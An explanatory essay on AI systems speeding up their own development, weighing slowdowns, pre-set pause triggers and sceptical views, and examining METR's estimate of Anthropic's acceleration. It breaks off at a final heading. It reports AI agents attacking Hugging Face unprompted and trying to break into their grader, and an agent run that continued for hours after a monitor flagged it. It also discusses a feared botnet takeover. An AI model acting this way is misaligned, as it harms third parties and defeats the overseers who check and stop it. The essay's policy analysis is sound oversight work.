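# Can oversight institutions keep pace when AI speeds up its own development?

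## How AI speeds up its own development, and why regulators compare it with algorithmic trading

AI-accelerated AI research is AI research and development that goes faster because AI systems do part of the work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now use those models to write code, monitor training and test ideas for the next ones. Anyone who wants to regulate AI therefore has to deal with a technology whose products help speed up its own development, which is unusual. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep pace with that acceleration.

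Over the past three decades, computer programs took over much of the buying and selling of shares, at speeds no official could follow, and securities regulators' response left a long record. The comparison with AI is limited because trading algorithms made trades faster but did not design their successors.

### What AI researchers do, and which parts AI now does

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers over billions of examples until the model's output is useful. A full-size training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so researchers try their ideas on small models first and scale up only what works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, follows a scheme from the research group Epoch AI in dividing the research process into six phases: deciding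 what to work on, designing the experiment, building the code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them.

Suppose a researcher suspects that more worked solutions in the training text would make a model better at chemistry. She has to choose that idea over a dozen others, design a comparison that would test it, write the code that selects the text, train two small models, watch for crashes, and interpret the scores. If the gain holds in larger models, her colleagues add the worked solutions to the training text for the next full-size model and evaluate that model before releasing it.

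Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), splits these tasks between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and fix bugs. AI moved into the engineers' work first, as the researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had expected. Before February 2025, Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By November 2026 the share was above 90%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

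Agents do much of this work. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, running programs and correcting its own errors. In mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour; by November the figure was 5.7. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeed without human help: 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

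People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran the experiments and closed 97% of the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

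Anthropic also tested models' judgement in the middle of a project. Its staff found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model of April 2026 beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

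Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February, meaning that agents completed most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected and approved. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. The figure calls for some caution because Anthropic relied on Claude to produce it. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff and agents carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

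### The feedback loop

Frontier developers often use a new model inside the company before they release it, so one of its first uses is to help build its successor. A machine-learning researcher told the Georgetown workshop that, on well-chosen tasks, models do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier developer described generating about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Developers also use models on a massive scale to filter training data and to mark solutions, which once needed human judgement.

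A model can also make training more efficient. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as gains in real training, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. Still, faster training code allows more experiments on the same chips, which bring a better model sooner, and that model can then work on the training code again.

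The parts of the job that AI has not sped up put a ceiling on the total. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest goes at the old speed, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast, the whole process goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole process could be at most 10 times as fast. Raising AI's share to 95% doubles that limit to 20. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that companies gain more from each further step they hand over than from the last, so they give up more and more by holding back.

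Human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude produced most of the code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Computing power also limits how much AI can speed up its own development, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them however quickly an agent wrote the code.

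Recursive self-improvement, a stronger idea than assistance, is a loop in which each AI system helps build a better one, with less and less human direction. The idea goes back to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a model that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and says that AI has not reached that point. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, came to a similar view after examining Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up comes mainly from AI that helps researchers,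 and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Some participants in the Georgetown debate see this as only an improvement in tools, like accountants' move from paper to spreadsheets. Salvaggio gives a reason to doubt that AI will go from assisting research to fully automating it, because current training rewards answers that a computer can check, which improves coding but not necessarily the judgement needed to choose a research problem. Regulators cannot wait for that debate to be settled, because even AI that only assists researchers, if it speeds up research enough, leaves officials less time to notice a new capability, understand it and intervene.

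### The pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, society can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He called this the dilemma of control. He did not expect better forecasting to solve it, and advised decision-makers to prefer choices that would be easy to reverse if they turned out to be wrong.

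In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave two reasons why law falls behind technology. Many legal frameworks are based on the assumption that technology will stay the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. Lawyers now call this lag the pacing problem.

Technology can make a law inadequate without anyone breaking it. *Move Fast and Break Things* (Chesterman, 2020) gives the example of divorce records. They were officially public, but an employer or a neighbour was unlikely to find one while each existed only as a single paper copy in a government office. Computers made the records searchable, so people lost the privacy they had had in practice, even though the rule stayed the same.

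AI-accelerated research worsens Collingridge's dilemma by shortening the interval between when officials know too little to act and when they can no longer change much. How much of that interval they use up depends on their response lag, which is the time from a technology's change or failure to a working rule or control that deals with it. The lag has five stages, and no single remedy shortens all of them.

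Regulators first have to notice a problem. Every trader can see a crash in share prices, but a laboratory could double its pace of research with no outward sign. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. Regulators then have to diagnose the problem, which takes data and expertise. US officials needed five months to explain the Flash Crash of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and largely recovered within half an hour.

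Writing a rule is slow partly by design. A US agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, consider them and adopt a final text, which opponents can then challenge in court. Putting the rule into force takes more time because firms must build the systems it requires. To enforce it, the agency must inspect firms and bring cases against those that ignore it. More money and staff can help an agency diagnose a failure faster, and perhaps inspect firms faster. They do much less to shorten a comment period, which exists to give people outside the agency time to object.

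### Trading machines and their regulators

Algorithmic trading is buying and selling in which a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. In its fastest form, high-frequency trading, firms use programs to place and cancel very many orders in fractions of a second, aiming for a tiny profit on each of many trades. Speed is so valuable in this business that one company, Chesterman recounts, spent $300 million on a dedicated cable between Chicago and New Jersey to save three milliseconds. He attributed around half of all trades to high-frequency traders.

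Most of these orders go to exchanges, marketplaces such as the New York Stock Exchange that match buyers with sellers. Two federal agencies divide the supervision of US markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934, oversees shares, bonds and the firms that deal in them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which dates from 1974, oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. But a single program can trade a share-index future, which the CFTC oversees, and the shares in that index, which the SEC oversees, in the same instant.

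Both agencies leave much of the daily rule-making and policing to self-regulatory organisations, which are exchanges or industry bodies that write and enforce rules under a government regulator's supervision. Examples include the New York Stock Exchange and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises brokers. They can fine or expel their members, and they submit rule changes to the SEC. A new control on trading may therefore start at an exchange, where the automated trading happens, and then go to the SEC for review.

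Chesterman uses algorithmic trading to think about AI in general. Buying a share is lawful whether a person or a program does it, so the legal problem comes from speed, because such systems may act faster than people can control them. Agents in AI research raise the same worry. Pistillo and colleagues recount an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. A monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and an employee began to look at it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours before the company stopped it. A government office would have started later and known less than the company's own staff, who had access to its systems.

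The other reason for the comparison is that private firms hold the data. Brokers and exchanges keep the records of orders and trades, so officials who want to reconstruct an event must get them from those firms. Frontier developers hold the logs of their agents' actions and the figures on how fast their research is going. They publish some of this voluntarily, at irregular intervals, and each developer uses its own measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what is going on inside AI laboratories.

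The comparison with algorithmic trading weakens where AI helps develop later AI. A program that trades a thousand times as fast as a person does not speed up the development of the next trading program, which programmers still have to write. Officials who spent three years on a rule for algorithmic trading therefore faced roughly three years' worth of change in the technology. With AI research, the amount of change depends on the acceleration factor, which is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. If the factor is 2, a three-year delay in responding allows six years of progress at the earlier pace. If the factor climbs steadily from 1 to 4 during the delay, the same three years allow seven and a half.

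## Three answers to whether oversight can keep pace

A response lag does harm only if the technology becomes dangerous before the rule arrives. Call the lag *L*, in years, and the average acceleration factor over that time *a*. By the time a control works, the technology has advanced by *a* × *L* years of progress, measured at the earlier pace. Let *M* be the margin, in the same units: the progress between the point at which officials could first recognise a danger and the point at which it does serious harm. Oversight keeps pace as long as

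*a* × *L* < *M*.

If the lag (*L*) is three years and the margin (*M*) is four, regulators act in time at the old pace of development but too late once the pace (*a*) doubles. The inequality can't be used for forecasting, because nobody can measure *M* and different dangers have different margins, but it is useful for showing what people disagree about. Some want to hold *a* down by slowing AI development. Others would shorten *L* by giving officials powers, measurements and automatic controls before they need them. Sceptics expect *a* to stay modest or *M* to be large, and think the burdens of special rules would outweigh their benefits.

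### Oversight will fall behind unless development slows

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies whose speed is in question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time.

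Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

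The case for slowing down needs four premises, and evidence could overturn any of them:

1. AI's capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to control them.
2. The gap tends to widen, because each better model speeds up work on the next.
3. Governments cannot speed up enough to make up the difference.
4. Developers and governments would put the extra time to good use.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, supports the first premise. In a letter of 29 November 2026, its director and research director told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

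Prime Minister Andy Burnham took up the warning before a parliamentary committee the next day. He said that AI might be approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He called for an international agreement on four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham shares Amodei's concern but did not ask anyone to slow down, so his proposal depends on better oversight at whatever speed the industry chooses.

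The premise about governments is supported by a longer record. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likened political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, the legal scholar Azzutti compared the dates of European financial rules with those of advances in trading technology and found that the rules consistently came later. He thinks the gap is now at its widest, about a decade after the European Union's last major reform in this area. He admits that the comparison is somewhat simplistic. It shows how late the rules were, but not how much harm the delay did.

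Chesterman adds that some harms of speed never produce an emergency. To win a price-fixing case, a competition authority traditionally had to prove that rivals had reached an understanding. Pricing programs can now track one another's prices and adjust within moments, so prices may stay high even though nobody agreed to anything and the programs never communicated. There is no crash to show when an automatic halt should begin. Chesterman doubts that circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move past a preset limit, will solve all the problems that fast AI systems raise. The work of Chesterman and Azzutti supports the claim that law arrives late, but neither of them proposes slowing the development of AI itself.

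In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a law with five elements, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Three concern risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators. The other two would directly limit the speed of development. One would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and the other would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day wait, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

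Amodei says that current models, unlike those of 2023, misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants to use the technology.

Others accept his premises and draw a harsher conclusion. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour does not save a driver who cannot see the edge, so he should stop the car. This is a serious difficulty for pacing, because slower progress helps only if somebody learns where the danger lies before reaching it, and the British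 institute's letter suggests that nobody yet has a method for that.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A company in the lead gains if everyone's position is frozen. The objection is strongest against a voluntary arrangement among developers and weaker against a law that officials enforce on all of them, which Amodei asked for two months later.

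### Oversight can keep pace if the powers come first

Institutions can get through most of the response lag before an emergency begins. While nothing is going wrong, a legislature can grant powers, an agency can write the rule and firms can build the systems it requires. Only detection and action then remain when the danger appears. Stock exchanges already work this way. When prices collapse, a circuit breaker halts trading without an official having to diagnose the fall or draft a rule.

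In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett designed a comparable arrangement for frontier developers. Each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers learn of the result and pause related work. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and work resumes only once it meets agreed safety thresholds. The arrangement has four versions. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the others, they sign an agreement among themselves, submit to a common auditor, or are required by law to pause.

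Unlike a general slowdown, such a scheme lets developers work at full speed until a model fails a test, so the public keeps the benefits of rapid progress and companies lose little if the feared capability never appears. People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on what to do if a specified danger arises.

They do have to specify the trigger, which is the measured quantity, and the level of it, that sets off a halt or an added safeguard. AI-accelerated research has no obvious quantity to measure. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Jackson addresses this problem by asking how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements of people and models call for stronger safeguards.

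Anthropic's own figures show why it is hard to choose a threshold. A rule that applied whenever AI wrote most of a company's code would have taken effect long ago, and one that applied only when a model designed its successor alone would probably come too late. A usable threshold lies between the two and could rest on the share of research that AI leads, the acceleration factor, or how long agents run without a person checking them. But a company can game any of these measures if it chooses how to count.

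A statute can avoid some of this by stating a principle and leaving the details for later. *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI* reports a 2025 discussion between two former CFTC commissioners, Kristin Johnson and Dan Berkovitz, organised by Norm Ai, a company that sells AI for legal and compliance work. Both defended technology-neutral principles, rules that set what must or must not happen whatever tool a firm uses.

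Johnson's example was the 1946 *Howey* case. A company had sold strips of a Florida orange grove along with a contract to tend the trees. The US Supreme Court held that the company was selling securities, because buyers had put money into a common enterprise and expected to profit from other people's work. Courts have since applied the same test to investments that did not exist in 1946, including cryptocurrency tokens. Such a principle does not go out of date when engineers change their methods, so Congress need not start again each time. Johnson warned, though, that AI differs from an investment product because it is now part of the markets' infrastructure and regulators use it too.

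The CFTC's experience is less encouraging. After the Flash Crash, it proposed a rule that would have licensed algorithmic traders and imposed controls on users and even programmers. It eventually chose a more principles-based approach that makes exchanges and intermediaries responsible for orderly markets. This could reflect a sensible preference for flexible rules, or it could show that detailed controls are hard to adopt even after a crisis has shown why they might be useful.

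Berkovitz added that preparing in advance is hard because legislators rarely find the political will to act on a danger before it does damage. The US Congress passed the Grain Futures Act after the First World War, the main securities laws after the crash that began the Great Depression, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. If the same holds for AI, officials will get the powers they need only after a disaster.

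Some preparation can go ahead without new legislation. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress has already outpaced several risk management practices. The institute wants to work with developers on better practices that could later become formal technical standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further through legislation. California and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework and describe their models' capabilities and risks. Anthropic would also require regular reports on a developer's overall risk and regular work with independent evaluators.

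Amodei's September plan would also place evaluators from organisations such as METR inside each company, with the same kind of access as employees, so they could check training as it happened. He cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic has voluntarily begun bringing in evaluators this way. He says a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Slowing down and preparing therefore overlap a good deal in practice, because nobody can enforce a limit on the pace of AI development without people who can see how fast it is moving.

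The two positions differ on whether preparation would be enough. It would be enough only if some quantity changed early enough to give warning, overseers noticed the change, and a halt took effect before the damage was done and lasted until somebody had fixed the problem. The British institute's letter is a problem here too, because a scheme that resumes work once a model is safe needs a reliable way to tell that it is.

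### Special measures are unnecessary, or harmful, for now

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest sceptical case. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people in control throughout. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the much slower process in which people and organisations adopt those products and rearrange their work around them. In their view, a breakthrough in methods does not speed up adoption.

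With electricity, for example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole buildings and retrained their workers. Caution slows adoption further in dangerous settings, often because early products disappoint. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. If AI causes harm only as fast as people adopt it, *M* is large and regulators have more time than the pace of research suggests.

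The two also doubt that AI research will accelerate out of control. They argue that more AI papers do not necessarily mean more progress, since researchers crowd around fashionable ideas and neglect others, as they neglected neural networks for decades. They accept that recursive self-improvement might be possible, but they expect automation to keep increasing gradually, as it has for years, with no single moment when AI takes over its own development. Salvaggio's doubt about AI's research judgement also points to gradual change, and so does Amdahl's law, as long as people and scarce chips remain part of the process.

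On this view, officials can control AI by deciding what power to give it, without having to match its speed. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the Flash Crash as a case in which automated systems did damage in a new way and regulators responded with new curbs on trading. Azzutti looks at the same field and sees law that is always late. They differ because they expect different things of a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor are content with a rule that follows a survivable failure, which is reasonable for a brief fall in share prices. Amodei, however, worries about failures that society might not get to learn from.

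Sceptics also think acting too early does harm. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, especially licensing. Licensing favours companies that can afford the lawyers. If only a handful of firms survive, a flaw in one model reaches a large part of the economy at once. And because each capability becomes cheaper to build every year, governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience: better defences where attacks would occur, more knowledge about how people use AI, and protection for whistleblowers.

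Fear that early rules would harden into licensing also motivated opponents of the May 2026 US order on reviewing models before release. The fear is plausible because an official who clears a dangerous model will take the blame, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when she delays a harmless one. She therefore has reason to ask for another test. Companies that have paid to pass the review also have reason to keep it, because it hinders their competitors. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse counts against such a rule, at least while nobody is sure what it should contain.

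Early rules may also regulate the wrong things. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, observes that many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static, uniform technology, so definitions written now may not fit future models. Unlike most sceptical arguments, this objection gets stronger the faster AI changes, and it does not depend on *a* being small.

Industry is divided. Parekh recounts that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed Amodei's September proposal within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models and would lose sales if they trained fewer, while a leading developer could gain from a slowdown. These commercial interests do not settle which side is right.

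The argument from slow adoption has a large gap. Slow adoption protects society from harms that need customers, but a frontier developer can use a model internally without any. A company was testing its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face. The AI Security Institute also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly conceded this point. In a late 2025 article written with people behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid self-improvement, they agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Officials therefore need to see what happens inside the companies, even if the sceptics are right about slow adoption.

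### The five points of disagreement

**How large is the acceleration?** METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, while Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own. Amodei's argument depends on this factor being large, or at least rising, because a government could in principle plan for a constant doubling of speed. The sceptics' argument depends on it levelling off as the work that AI cannot do takes up more of the time. The factor matters less to people who favour prepared controls, because a trigger works at any speed that leaves enough time between a model crossing the threshold and being able to do harm. But that time shrinks as the factor grows. The factor may also differ between skills, so a model that improves twice as fast at well-defined tasks may not improve twice as fast at choosing research problems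 or breaking into computers.

**How fast can institutions act?** Berkovitz's history suggests that legislatures act after a crisis, which would be a problem for both of the active remedies. A compulsory speed limit is itself a law, subject to the same hearings, drafting and court challenges as any other, so if Congress is too slow to oversee AI research, it may also be too slow to impose a limit. None of the bills before Congress that would regulate frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. Amodei proposes that companies begin voluntarily, which again raises Karpf's question about who is in charge. Sceptics can accept slow institutions as long as there is plenty of time, and some consider the delay useful because it lets officials learn what they are regulating.

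**Do automatic halts work?** An exchange can stop trading because every trade passes through its computers and it can constantly monitor the price, which is the quantity that matters. A halt also does little harm, as the shares are still there when trading resumes. AI research cannot be stopped from one place, and a developer that stops alone may lose its lead to one that does not, so Alaga and Schuett want the others to pause too. A fixed waiting period avoids the problem of choosing a trigger by applying to every significantly better model, dangerous or not. Sceptics consider this breadth its main defect, while Häggström objects that the measure is too weak because a brief delay does not change where AI development ends up.

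**Can overseers see enough?** The time an acceleration goes unnoticed inside a company counts towards *L*. The three camps are closest on this question. Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies, Burnham wants developers to disclose what they know, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be able to follow the industry. They differ over what the information is for. A sceptic would use it to find out whether stronger measures are necessary. A circuit breaker demands much more, because it needs a number that is available promptly, hard for companies to manipulate, and comparable between them.

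**Can overseers speed up too?** Johnson suggested that regulators might use AI to supervise the AI systems of the firms they oversee. If these tools sped up regulators as much as AI speeds up developers, *L* would shrink as *a* grew and their product would stay the same. But Amdahl's law applies to government as well as to AI research, so the steps that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose that a three-year response consists of one year of analysis and drafting, which AI makes ten times as fast, and two years of consultation, litigation and building systems, which AI does not speed up. The response would then take 2.1 years, or 30% less time. A regulator that uses AI to check AI must also trust the system doing the checking, and the British institute's letter gives little reason for that trust.

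## How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed estimate of the acceleration factor comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and covers a single company. METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, studied its internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The assessment warns that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

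Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That judgement covers only well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. If regulators take three years to respond, a factor of 1.3 allows 3.9 years of progress at the earlier pace, and a factor of 3 allows nine years.

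### How METR measured progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. No single benchmark is useful for long, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones solve almost all of it. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. METR used Anthropic's version, the AECI. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method.

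The index uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who had taken different tests. Each model gets a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, in the same units. In the usual form of the theory, the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves is

1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))),

where *k* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *C* equals *D*, the model solves half the tasks. With *k* at 1, a model one unit better solves 73% of them, two units better 88%, and three units better 95%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *k* that come closest to reproducing all the scores at once. The models need not all take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

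METR then plotted each model's capability against its date. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day most employees got access to it. METR fitted one straight line to the scores from before October 2025 and another to the later scores. The acceleration factor is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. METR got 1.9, which means that one year now brings roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate.

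The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it leaves out some of the uncertainty. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed move the estimate anywhere between 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, and 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. They matter because capability has no natural unit, so nobody can directly observe whether going from 88% to 95% on a benchmark takes as much progress as going from 50% to 73%.

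Besides the index, METR had figures from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, and it calculated from them that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

### Why the ratio may be too high

The ratio of recent to earlier rates of progress can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads METR's graph as showing recent scores rising by about 29 points a year. A factor of 1.9 therefore implies that scores rose by about 15 points a year before that. If that earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal pace was 20 points a year, comparing recent progress with the normal pace would give a factor of only 1.45.

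METR gave Anthropic's comparatively slow past growth as one reason its estimate might be too high, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

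The choice of benchmarks can inflate the ratio too. Suppose models start to improve three times as fast at coding but no faster at anything else. An index that gives coding half the weight will show a factor of about 2, and one that gives it a fifth will show about 1.4. Developers also decide what to train their models on, so benchmark scores may rise faster than general ability. Once the best models solve nearly everything on most benchmarks, their position on the scale depends on the few hard benchmarks that remain.

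Some of the acceleration that METR measured may reflect a single jump in scores rather than a lasting change of slope. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger family than its earlier Opus models and scored much higher, so the released models alone could be read as showing one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because adding them raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a change of slope, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. On those numbers, the jump accounts for less than a third of the measured acceleration.

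Two straight lines are a crude description of progress that may be speeding up gradually. When Epoch AI examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it considered seven possible shapes for the trend, from one straight line to an exponential curve. Dprkay suspects that Anthropic's factor was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. That would be more worrying for regulators than a constant 1.9, because the factor would still be rising.

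### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and the contributions add up, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It also thought that factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

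Hiring may be one such factor. METR quotes 11 researchers, and by dprkay's count two of them mentioned hiring, one as the biggest cause and the other as one of the two biggest.

A more serious rival explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived and before coding agents were good enough to explain the change. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that its pseudonymous writer has continued since then, suggests that the second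 change may have been the same advance reaching Anthropic a year late. The industry's best models are not improving at four times the original pace, as they would be if coding agents had added a further doubling to the first.

Both explanations predict one bend in Anthropic's line in late 2025, so the published graph can't show which is right. METR's case for the AI explanation therefore depends on interviews and on internal data that the public cannot see. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take two days, and that with AI they now test many more. This is good evidence that AI changed how they work, but weaker evidence of how much the extra experiments improved the models.

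### Why researchers can be 12 times faster when progress only doubles

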